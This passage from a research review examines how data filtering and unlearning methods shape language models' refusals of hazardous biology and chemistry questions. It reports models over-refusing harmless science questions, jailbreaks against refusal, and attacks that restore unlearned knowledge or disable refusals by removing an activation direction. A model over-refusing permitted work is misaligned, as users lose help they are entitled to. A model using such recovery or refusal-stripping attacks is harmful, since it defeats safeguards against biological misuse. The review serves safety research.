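This account may also explain why the other two filters did not help. A document-filtered model still sees medical words during training, in the pages that pass the filter, so the words are familiar, but it learns too little medicine to group them as well as the unfiltered model does. Loss masking also leaves the words in the training input.

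An experiment on chess shows how much a model can learn this way. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on the moves of chess games. They left replies to check in the text but did not train the models to predict them, which closely resembles loss masking. Their 64-million-parameter model put almost half its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. But the legal reply it rated most probable was the move actually played in 64 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent by chance.

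The masked skill was therefore quite familiar to the model. This familiarity came mainly from the rest of chess rather than from reading the replies, since models trained only on games without any check ranked the legal replies almost as well. Less medical knowledge can probably be inferred this way, because nobody can derive the cause of botulism from general rules. Still, a larger model will infer more about a missing subject from related ones, so text on that subject may look less unfamiliar to it. Rathi and Radford's finding that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size suggests the opposite, so it is unclear how well the shortcut would work in a much larger model.

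### Telling neurology from infectious disease

If the filtered models only detect unfamiliar text, they should have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers from medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post papers before peer review. They fitted probes to separate papers in the neurology section from those in the infectious disease section. Both fields fall largely within the removed subject.

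Probes on the token-filtered models did substantially worse at this than probes on the unfiltered or document-filtered model, but all the models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text. The explanation predicts this pattern. These results are the best support for it, since the refusal test alone can't show which cue the models used.

Token filtering helped a model refuse medicine as a whole but blurred the differences within it. Document filtering preserved more of those differences, but in the refusal test it produced the model that refused indiscriminately. These results don't establish a trade-off, because the refusal test used models with 1.8 billion parameters and the medRxiv test used models with 61 million. Small token-filtered models also did worse at recognizing medical tokens, but that gap closed with size, so the gap between neurology and infectious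 disease might close too.

It is also unclear what the probes classified, because the paper's main text describes classifying tokens and the figure's caption describes classifying documents. A document contains more evidence of its subject than a single token does, so a model that confuses neurology with infectious disease across a whole document has lost more than one that confuses them at a single token.

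Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects, but argue that it is enough for refusal training. Their argument holds if the developer wants to refuse the whole subject. It is less reassuring for virology, where most questions are harmless. Lee and colleagues also found that refusals became more selective as a model retained more hazardous knowledge. A model that can't tell neurology from infectious disease has little chance of separating dangerous from harmless work on the same virus, because those are much more alike.

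### What later experiments add

No one appears to have independently replicated the refusal test yet. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did rebuild the filtering, again with medicine as the proxy subject and FineWeb-Edu as the training text, for models of 113 million to about a billion parameters. To document filtering, their own method adds one step after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining that makes the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents.

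The table gives their results for the largest models. The first two columns show how much each method raised the model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, compared with no filtering. A larger rise means the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. The last column shows how much medical text later fine-tuning required for the model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

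| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Glarou and Jaggi confirm that token removal removes more medical knowledge than document filtering. It also did more damage to biology in their models, though they did not tune the two filters to do equal collateral damage. Undoing token removal took 2.2 times as much text as undoing document filtering, a smaller advantage than the factor of almost nine implied by the ratios Rathi and Radford report for their largest models. Those models were nearly twice as large as Glarou and Jaggi's, which may explain some of the difference.

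The last column matters for recognition as well as for tampering, because loss on medical papers is a fairly direct measure of how unfamiliar they are to a model. After training on 230,000 tokens, about the length of two novels, the token-removal model's loss was no higher than that of a model trained on unfiltered data. If refusal depends on unfamiliarity, a developer could weaken it by accident, such as by later fine-tuning the model on biology papers that contain some medicine. Neither paper tested whether refusals survive such training. Unfamiliarity may be even easier to lose when a search puts medical text directly in the model's context.

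*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) offers some evidence for the opposing view, that models should be exposed to unsafe material and learn to judge it. It describes 1.7-billion-parameter models, also pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, whose training text included reflections on what is safe and unsafe. These models classified safety better than models that received safety training only after pretraining. But the test measures how well a model judges safety in general, and a model could do well on it without being better at recognizing a particular subject.

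*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it examines how much refusing out of ignorance has in common with refusing because of danger. The researchers compared the two in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 213 sets of four matched prompts that they wrote. Each set had one prompt about something invented or unknowable, one request for something real but sensitive, and two close variants of these that a model should answer.

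Son and colleagues measured how the model's activations shifted between prompts it refused and matching prompts it answered, once for unanswerable prompts and once for sensitive ones. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). So the two kinds of refusal share much of their mechanism. But a probe trained to separate unanswerable prompts from answerable ones was only 58 to 63 percent accurate at separating sensitive prompts from harmless ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. A probe trained on sensitive and harmless prompts was 80 to 86 percent accurate on unanswerable and answerable ones.

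A boundary learned from unanswerable prompts was therefore a poor guide to which prompts were dangerous. However, no subject had been removed from these models' knowledge, and the unanswerable prompts concerned things like fictional people, so the result applies only loosely to filtering. A developer who filters out virology deliberately makes dangerous material unfamiliar, and a crude boundary may be good enough for prompts that are both. It would do little for a dangerous question phrased in everyday words, because those words would still be familiar to a filtered model.

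## Telling hazardous from harmless questions within a subject

A model that refuses unfamiliar questions can avoid a whole subject, but most developers would want it to answer the harmless questions in that subject and refuse only the hazardous ones. This is hazard discrimination, and it may need knowledge that domain recognition does not. Suppose one user asks which part of a virus's surface protein a vaccine should target, and another asks which changes to that protein would stop certain antibodies from binding. Both questions are about a viral surface protein, so a model that recognizes virology will recognize both as virology. Recognizing that the second user may be asking how to defeat a vaccine requires knowledge of what those antibodies do. That knowledge may not settle whether to refuse, because a public-health laboratory might ask the same question in order to track new variants.

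*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. One of its tasks asks an AI agent to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin. This request is legitimate and resembles work on antivenoms, although it contains the word "toxin". Another task asks for a standard protocol to produce and purify the protein in an attached file. Its wording contains nothing alarming, but the protein is a toxin, and the agent can only discover this by analyzing the sequence.

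Rathi and Radford's probe results weakly suggest that removing knowledge harms a model's ability to tell hazardous from harmless questions within a subject, since their token-filtered models had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab, who studied refusal in models that keep their hazardous knowledge.

### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

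The Token Inoculation method ties hazardous answers to a special token that only the developer can insert. It adds two training stages to a finished chat model.

1. In continued pretraining, the model reads 5,000 documents from the biology corpus that accompanies WMDP, mixed with 10,000 general documents. A script places the special token before each sentence that it scores as hazardous, about 40 percent of the sentences in the biology documents.
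2. In fine-tuning, the model learns to answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on the same corpus, with the token placed just before each answer. It also learns to refuse 500 of those questions when the token is absent. About 7,000 examples of general chat, common-sense questions and grade-school science keep its ordinary abilities intact.

The token never appears in normal use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer the rest. Training never teaches the model to write the token.

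The script's hazard score is crude. Lee and colleagues collected sentences with laboratory terms, such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", and sentences with clinical terms, like "patient" and "outbreak". They scored every other sentence by how far its wording leaned toward the laboratory group. In a document on Epstein-Barr virus, the script marked a textbook immunology sentence about the immune cells that control infected cells. The token therefore means "experimental biology" more than "dangerous". The 2,000 questions had to pass the same threshold, so the model probably learned to refuse some harmless ones too.

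Lee and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through an API, which returns the model's output but keeps its weights private. Token Inoculation depends on this assumption because someone with the weights could supply the token themselves. When Lee and colleagues supplied it, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 80.4 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 79.2 percent before this training. Token Inoculation therefore can't replace knowledge removal in a model with public weights.

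Typing the token into the question did not get the model to answer more WMDP questions. Refusals rose from 86.3 to 88.8 percent, and to 97.3 percent when the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, broke the typed string into ordinary pieces. With the string split this way, refusals also rose from 25.3 to 77.7 percent on harmless virology questions and from 20.4 to 50.4 percent on general biology questions, although the model still refused only 2.9 percent of questions outside science and technology. This could be a problem for a system that reads messy text from the web, since a few odd characters were enough to cause the extra refusals.

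### How selective the refusals were

Lee and colleagues compared the marked model with one given plain refusal training, which used the same general examples and refusals but no marked answers. They also tested several unlearning methods, including RMU, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, and NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a model away from specified answers. The hazardous set was WMDP's biology questions, and the closest harmless set was the 166 virology questions in MMLU.

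They define refusal selectivity as

$$S = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{harmless}}}{r_{\text{hazardous}}}$$

where $r_{\text{harmless}}$ and $r_{\text{hazardous}}$ are the shares of harmless and hazardous questions that the model refuses. A model that refuses both at the same rate scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. When the questions had no answer options, the marked model refused 30.1 percent of harmless questions and 87.9 percent of hazardous ones. The ratio is 0.34, so its selectivity is 0.66. Plain refusal training gave 48.2 and 94.7 percent, a ratio of 0.51 and a selectivity of 0.49.

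The table gives the other results from this test, in percent. "Actionable" is the share of all responses to hazardous questions in which at least one of three judge models flagged procedures, quantities, materials or similar detail that could help someone produce or enhance a biological hazard.

| Model | Hazardous refused | Hazardous answered correctly | Actionable | Harmless refused | Harmless answered correctly |
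|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Plain refusal training | 94.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 8.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 2.5 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

The selectivity formula can give a perfect score to a model that refuses almost nothing. In this table, RMU refused 0.4 percent of hazardous questions and no harmless ones, so it scores 1. Selectivity is therefore informative only alongside the refusal rate on hazardous questions. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, uses a geometric mean that penalizes both blanket refusal and blanket compliance. A simple version, which combines the share of harmless questions a model doesn't refuse with the share of hazardous ones it does, gives 0.78 for Token Inoculation, 0.70 for plain refusal training and 0.06 for RMU.

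The original model refused only 0.5 percent of the hazardous questions, so the table doesn't show that unlearning destroyed its refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that refusals of WMDP questions nearly vanish when a model must choose a letter, but the models here wrote their own answers, so the question format doesn't explain the low rate. Nobody gave the unlearned models any refusal training afterward.

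RMU got 91.2 percent of the hazardous questions wrong, but a wrong answer can still contain dangerous detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the judges flagged 38.7 percent of RMU's responses, compared with 88.7 percent of the original model's and 8.5 percent of the marked model's. The judges did not see the correct answers, so they may have flagged invented procedures that would never work, and the true shares of dangerous responses are probably lower.

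The difference in selectivity between 0.66 and 0.49 is based on one training run for each method. It comes mostly from about 30 harmless questions that the model refused after plain refusal training but not after Token Inoculation. The multiple-choice version shows a difference in the same direction, with the model refusing 97 of 166 questions after plain refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. Lee and colleagues also combined safety and usefulness into one score from 0 to 1, averaged over three runs, and Token Inoculation scored highest on all five models they tried. The scores for plain refusal training varied widely. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 it averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while on Phi-4 it scored 0.76, close to Token Inoculation's 0.79.

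To see where the refusals fell, the researchers also took each model's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question and reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most. About 43 percent of the harmless virology questions were in the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous ones. The main dimension ran roughly from harmless to hazardous. Plain refusal training produced a simple cutoff along it, and at any given position the model was about equally likely to refuse a harmless question and a hazardous one. The marked model refused up to 100 percent of the hazardous questions at the hazardous end but only about a third of the harmless ones there, so it must have used other information to tell them apart.

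### Does knowing the answers make refusals more selective?

Lee and colleagues think this further information is the answer. In their view, the marked model refuses based on the response it would otherwise give, so better knowledge of the hazardous answers should make its refusals more precise.

To test this, they varied the share of marked training answers that were correct, in five steps from 30 to 100 percent, and kept the refusals and general examples the same. They ran each step with five random seeds. To gauge how much hazardous knowledge each model had retained, they measured how many WMDP questions it answered correctly with the token supplied. They also measured how selectively it refused without the token.

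Models that retained more accuracy on hazardous questions refused more selectively. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was 0.54 over 24 runs with single-letter training answers and 0.68 over 15 runs with answers several sentences long. One-sentence answers gave a weaker trend in the same direction.

This is evidence for their account, and stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models would be. But the researchers randomized only the share of correct training answers, and the accuracy each model retained could also vary for other reasons. For the long answers, they also report a correlation of 0.52 (p = 0.045) with the assigned share, which is the cleaner estimate of a causal effect. They excluded one of the 25 multiple-choice runs because its refusal rates, which also determine selectivity, fell outside limits they had set.

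The larger problem is that wrong answers add noise to the training as well as ignorance. When only 30 percent of the training answers were correct, they were little better than guesses. The model also knew much of the subject before each run. Training it on wrong letters need not have erased that knowledge, and may only have taught it to answer unreliably after the token. The conflicting examples could then have made it worse at choosing what to refuse, regardless of what it still knew. Leaving out some of the answers instead of corrupting them, or corrupting answers about an unrelated subject, would have helped to separate these effects.

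The study did not test a model that was trained to refuse after its hazardous knowledge had been removed. Such a test would give the same refusal training to an intact model and to one without the hazardous knowledge, then compare how often each refused harmless virology questions. The model with plain refusal training can't substitute for the one without the knowledge, because it started with the same knowledge as the marked model. It still refused almost half of the harmless questions, so having the knowledge was not enough to make refusals selective. The marked model had also practiced using that knowledge on the same questions it learned to refuse.

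### Too few harmless examples

The fine-tuning data may be a simpler explanation for the poor selectivity of plain refusal training. It paired research-level biology questions with refusals, and the only science questions it paired with answers were at grade-school level. A model could learn from this to refuse anything that looks like advanced biology. The marked model's data included 2,000 advanced biology questions with answers, although a token preceded each answer.

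Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied this kind of overgeneralization outside biology. They took harmful requests from a refusal training set and had GPT-4o remove the harmful part while keeping the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help retrieving documents from one legally. A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6 percent of these harmless versions before refusal training and 71 percent afterward, even though the training also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The rate was 45 percent for the paraphrases furthest from the original wording.

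Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training mix with 248 harmless requests built from the refused ones. The table shows the effect on the same model.

| Requests refused (%) | Before refusal training | With ordinary instructions | With matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

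The change raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered on one benchmark from 1.4 to 8.0 percent, but refusals became far more selective without any added hazardous knowledge. Matched examples fixed only part of the problem, since the model still refused many more harmless requests than it did before its refusal training. It is uncertain how well such examples would work in virology, where the harmless and hazardous versions of a question may differ by a technical detail.

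Lee and colleagues seem to have noticed the same risk. When they applied their method to cybersecurity, they added 2,979 harmless security questions with answers, because models otherwise tend to refuse security questions too broadly. Token Inoculation still kept more accuracy on harmless questions than the other methods at the same level of hazardous accuracy. If the plain refusal models had the same extra questions, as the design implies, this is some evidence against the simpler explanation. But the comparison covers only accuracy, not refusal rates, so it doesn't establish whether refusals were more selective. In biology, they could have tested the explanation directly by training both models on harmless virology questions with answers.

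### Expert models that refuse harmless science

Several of the largest commercial models often refuse harmless science questions, even though they know far more biology than a 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that expertise alone doesn't make a model refuse selectively. But the evidence is hard to interpret because the providers' own filters may cause some of the refusals, and none of the studies varied what a model knew.

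*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused between 8.0 and 99.4 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. The highest rate was on a test of diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms. Every refusal on that test was a block that returned no text, so a filter was probably the cause, not the model's own judgment. On medical licensing questions, the model refused 17.4 percent, and 92.3 percent of those refusals concerned basic science, which made up only 45.1 percent of the questions it answered. When it did answer, it was at least as accurate as the three other models in the study.

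*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts, 96.4 percent, but it also refused 23.7 percent of the harmless ones, for a selectivity of 0.75. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in borderline topics, such as basic or widely known facts about risky subjects, and it answered most general biology questions. This is the pattern to expect if a model can easily recognize a risky subject but has trouble judging which questions within it are dangerous. Most of the other models answered over 98 percent of the harmless prompts, but many of them also answered most of the dangerous ones.

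A system can become more selective in what it refuses without any change in what its model knows. Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro after Google had changed its safeguards. It refused 73.5 percent of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5 percent, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all refusals now came from Google's filter, whereas none had before.

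A model can also get worse at telling harmless requests from hazardous ones without losing knowledge. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in the target protein. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3 percent of the requests about harmless human proteins and all of those about the most dangerous targets. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also refused all of the most dangerous requests, but it refused 76.6 percent of the harmless ones, and it is unlikely to have known less biology. Grok 4.20 separated the two groups best, refusing 3.0 percent of the harmless requests and 81.7 percent of the most dangerous ones. However, the danger levels came mostly from official lists of organisms and toxins, so a model could do well by recognizing names. Some of the "dangerous" labels are also debatable, because a protein that binds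 to a bacterial toxin might be a treatment.

Research on chemistry has found similar results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with how often they refused harmful chemistry requests. Some knowledgeable models refused 60 to 90 percent of the requests, but most refused fewer than 40 percent, so knowledge alone does not make a model refuse. *SafeMol* (2026) describes a model that learned to refuse laboratory procedures for hazardous molecules but also refused some for harmless ones. The harmless molecules it refused did not especially resemble the hazardous ones in its training data, so close chemical similarity doesn't explain these mistakes.

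Sometimes a model refuses a question only because it names a hazardous chemical. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether a chemical-weapons precursor has a smell when the question named the compound, but answered correctly when the question gave the molecule's structure in a standard text notation. This is one compound, and the model refused a question about a nerve agent in both forms. Still, the example shows that a model with extensive knowledge of chemistry can miss a hazard when the question doesn't name it.

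Wintermute and colleagues tested such unlabeled hazards on a larger scale, with 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 tasks that hid a danger in data such as a sequence file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more dangerous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that both rates depended mainly on wording. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could examine the data.

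When the researchers asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the tasks with hidden dangers, compared with 13 percent without that question. The improvement is small, and Wintermute and colleagues call it preliminary because the filters left few runs to examine. It may also have come from telling the agents to look for a danger. But an agent has to use biological knowledge, its own or a tool's, to find a toxin in an unlabeled sequence, so removing a model's knowledge would be most likely to hurt in these cases.

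## How unlearned models react to hazardous text

An unlearned model has to process hazardous text differently from ordinary text, because otherwise it would either keep the hazardous knowledge or lose its general ability. It must therefore contain some kind of detector, even if nobody designed one. In the most common methods, though, this detector only disrupts the model's processing, and the training doesn't connect it to a refusal or a warning.

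### Two texts passing through RMU

RMU trains a model to move its activations on forget text toward a fixed random vector while keeping its activations on retain text close to their original values. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the fixed vector were (12, 16). A token in a virology paper, which is forget text, originally produces (3, −1). Its squared distance from the fixed vector is 81 + 289, or 370, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. A token in an encyclopedia article about a cathedral, which is retain text, originally produces (2, 2). Its penalty starts at zero because the edited model begins as a copy of the original, and grows only if training moves the activation. If training succeeds, the virology activation ends up near (12, 16), about six times its original length, and the cathedral activation stays near (2, 2).

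Li and colleagues, who devised RMU, compute these penalties at one layer and change the weights only in that layer and the two before it.

1. The early layers process the paper and the article as they always did.
2. In the three edited layers, the paper's activations grow and turn toward the random vector, while the article's activations hardly change.
3. The later layers, whose weights are also unchanged, continue normally with the article. For the paper, they receive a large vector that has little to do with its content, and the model writes something wrong or incoherent.

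The same weights have to produce both results, so they must respond to some difference between the texts, and the training data determines which one. Li and colleagues used biology papers related to WMDP's questions as forget text and Wikipedia articles as retain text. They had also collected harmless biology text to retain, but RMU worked better when the two kinds of text were clearly different. A model can satisfy this training by distinguishing biology papers from encyclopedia articles, without detecting danger. That would explain why RMU damaged knowledge of harmless virology, and it means the detector shows at most that the model recognizes the domain.

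Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, measured how sharply such a model separates the texts. They used a close relative of RMU that adds the random vector to the original activations instead of replacing them with it. On WMDP text, the activations of the edited Zephyr-7B had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with those of the original model, and accuracy fell from 54.4 to 26.5 percent. When they drew a new random vector at every training step, the effects canceled out, the similarity stayed at 0.98, and the model forgot almost nothing. A fixed vector therefore shifts the activations in much the same way for everything the model treats as forget text.

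The mark can also appear on harmless text. In one test, a Mistral model edited with a random vector gave no valid answer for 93.2 percent of the positive film reviews it had to label, although the original model always gave one. The other random-vector runs on film reviews produced few invalid answers, so this run may have been badly tuned.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking uses a similar idea without a fixed target. It compares the activations of the original and edited models on the same text, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, write its two penalties as

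$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

and minimize a weighted sum of them.

For an answer that explains how to build a bomb, the penalty starts at 1, because the two models are identical at the start of training and the cosine between their activations is 1. The penalty falls as training turns the new activations away from the old ones. It reaches zero when they are at right angles, and turning them further doesn't lower it. For an answer about business etiquette, any movement raises the penalty, so the activations stay where they were.

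When a model trained with circuit breaking begins to write the bomb instructions, its activations differ from the original model's, and the later layers can't continue the text properly. RMU pushes the activations for all such text toward one vector, whereas circuit breaking only requires that they no longer resemble the original ones. Neither formula specifies what the model should write instead.

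### What the models write instead

Li and colleagues took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP and reworded them so that the original Yi-34B model refused to answer. An automated jailbreak attack then got the original model to answer within 50 steps, while the model unlearned with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500. The gibberish revealed no hazardous knowledge, but it also gave no sign that the model had recognized the request as dangerous.

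Two prompts tested under attack are weak evidence about ordinary use. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods more systematically, measuring how often a model declined a question about forgotten material or said that it was unsure. Models unlearned with RMU, related methods or methods based on gradient ascent seldom did either, even when the researchers added a strong reminder to the prompt. This agrees with the near-zero refusal rate that Lee and colleagues found for RMU. In one example, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a description of the drug, and a model unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens.

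Gu and colleagues found that several gradient-ascent models were choosing a multiple-choice answer by its position on the list, whatever it contained. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an extra option, these models chose it often, which looked like admitting ignorance. The models still chose the option after the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California, but the rate fell toward chance when its position varied at random.

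Fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers made the model refuse more often, but it still answered many WMDP questions correctly, so the refusals hid knowledge it still had. Gu and colleagues had more success with ReVa, which starts from an RMU model and trains its activations on forget text to align with a direction associated with refusal. With ReVa, the share of questions the model declined both at first and after a follow-up was nearly double that of the next best method. This suggests that developers can train a model to refuse on topics it has unlearned with RMU. But the model refuses by saying it doesn't know, so it may stop refusing once a search supplies the answer.

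The choice of vector matters a great deal for refusal, as Dang and colleagues found. They fitted a probe to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones and used its direction in place of the random vector. The forget text was still about biology and cybersecurity, but the effects reached requests of every kind:

| Edit to Llama-3-8B | Instructions tested | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
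|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random vector | Harmless | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Harmless | 3.8 | 100.0 |
| Remove a random direction | Harmful | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Remove the harmfulness direction | Harmful | 98.1 | 1.9 |

In the last row, unlearning clearly destroyed refusal. The researchers intended this result, and the edit also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost nine points. Still, it shows that an edit trained on two technical subjects can disable refusals generally if it removes the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing a random direction did not affect refusals, but it also removed very little knowledge. Adding a random vector is the edit closest to RMU, but its figures cover only harmless instructions, so they don't show whether RMU weakens refusal of harmful ones.

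Adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test but lowered its MMLU score by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the refusals.

### Forgetting theft and forgetting bombs

Unlearning can nonetheless make a model much safer. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests, such as how to set up a device that steals credit card numbers, and 1,000 ordinary conversations. They then tested the models on 100 different harmful requests, using jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, reports that across more than 100 runs, unlearning cut the success rate of attacks on unseen questions from over 70 percent to under 10 percent. They call this a ripple effect, because a model that unlearns the steps for theft also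 seems to unlearn the steps for making a bomb.

Their own method, Safe Unlearning, minimizes the sum of three losses. One lowers the probability of harmful answers, one preserves ordinary answers, and one rewards the model for writing a refusal. Because of that third loss, the method's success can't show that unlearning alone teaches a model to refuse. RMU and circuit breaking, as Zhang and colleagues define them, contain no such reward, so they are a better test of whether it does. The table gives the results for ten handwritten jailbreaks applied to the unseen requests, and for harmless questions that sound harmful.

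| Method | Rewards refusal | Unsafe answers, Mistral (%) | Unsafe answers, Llama (%) | Harmless refused, Mistral (%) | Harmless refused, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | No | 74.2 | 67.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Refusal training | Yes | 27.3 | 54.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| RMU | No | 14.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breaking | No | 7.4 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | Yes | 1.7 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 29.6 |

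RMU and circuit breaking blocked far more unsafe answers than refusal training did, so the protection doesn't depend on rewarding refusals. But a classifier counted only unsafe answers and would have treated gibberish the same as a polite refusal. The low rates of unsafe answers for RMU and circuit breaking therefore show that the models stopped helping, but not that they declined. Zhang and colleagues say that unlearning harmful answers is not enough, because the model would still lack a suitable way to respond.

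The baseline also makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because the models with no defense had been fine-tuned on the ordinary conversations, which can weaken existing safety training. One attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, still succeeded against RMU on Mistral 52 percent of the time.

The explanation for the ripple effect is more relevant to recognition than the success rates are. Zhang and colleagues plotted the original Llama model's activations and found that harmful answers to questions about different crimes clustered together, apart from harmless ones. An edit that disrupts a few members of the cluster can then disrupt the rest. On this account, the ripple effect relies on recognition that the model had already learned before unlearning.

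After Safe Unlearning, the Llama model still made this distinction in its answers. Openings such as "Here are some ways" became far less likely in answers to harmful requests, but the probability of "Here" in an answer about Japanese business etiquette fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The model also gave detailed, useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions close to the forgotten material, such as how cash machines work, and Mistral did so for 99.

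These results are encouraging, but they concern blatant crimes, which a model can recognize from everyday language. Virology is harder because its hazardous and harmless texts look alike. Zhang and colleagues found that their method often failed when the harm was subtle or depended on the purpose, as with building a chemical sprayer. They also removed particular harmful answers but left the model's knowledge of the surrounding subjects, so the experiment doesn't test a model that has lost a whole field.

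### Getting the knowledge back

Much of the knowledge that unlearning appears to remove can be recovered. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) showed this early on. One of its techniques takes the difference between an unlearned model's average activations on hazardous prompts and its average activations on Wikipedia text and exam questions. This gives a direction that separates hazardous text from the rest. Deleting that direction from the activations (for RMU, only in layers 5 to 7) can bring the knowledge back.

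In effect, the attack locates the model's detector for hazardous text and disables it. Simple averaging is enough to locate the detector, which suggests that the model separates hazardous text from other text very clearly, and that much of the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights but blocked by the detector.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the correct answers to WMDP questions from RMU models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this to mean that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge superficially. But they conceded that RMU, which edits only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". A probe can miss an answer that is still present in the activations in scrambled form.

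A probe for the subject of the text would probably have given the opposite result, because RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same vector. An RMU model's activations may therefore indicate virology more clearly than the original model's, while containing almost no usable information about which answer is right.

Later work also found that fine-tuning quickly reverses RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to RMU mostly altering activations along the directions in which they vary most, where further training can easily undo the changes. The paper proposes a variant that mainly targets directions in which activations vary less.

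Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that RMU adds little to a model trained without most medical text. For their models with 521 million parameters, the table shows how much loss on medical questions rose compared with no filtering, before and after each model was fine-tuned enough to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. DETER is their own method, document filtering with suppression.

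| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Medical tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 | 120,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 | 160,000 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 | 1,580,000 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU and DETER models appeared to have equally little hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on 160,000 tokens removed nearly all of the effect that RMU had added to filtering. Removing as much of DETER's effect took ten times as much text, and DETER kept more of its effect on medical questions.

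Glarou and Jaggi found an even larger gap between apparent and lasting ignorance when they varied how DETER trains. An optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights, keeps running averages of past updates. In a model with 113 million parameters, using one set of averages for both learning and suppression raised the loss by 10.99 on medical papers and by 25.60 on papers from a neighboring subject, non-medical biology. Using separate sets raised it by 0.47 and 0.57. Although the shared averages made the model look far more ignorant, restoring the suppressed knowledge took about the same amount of fine-tuning in both versions.

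### What deeper removal puts at risk

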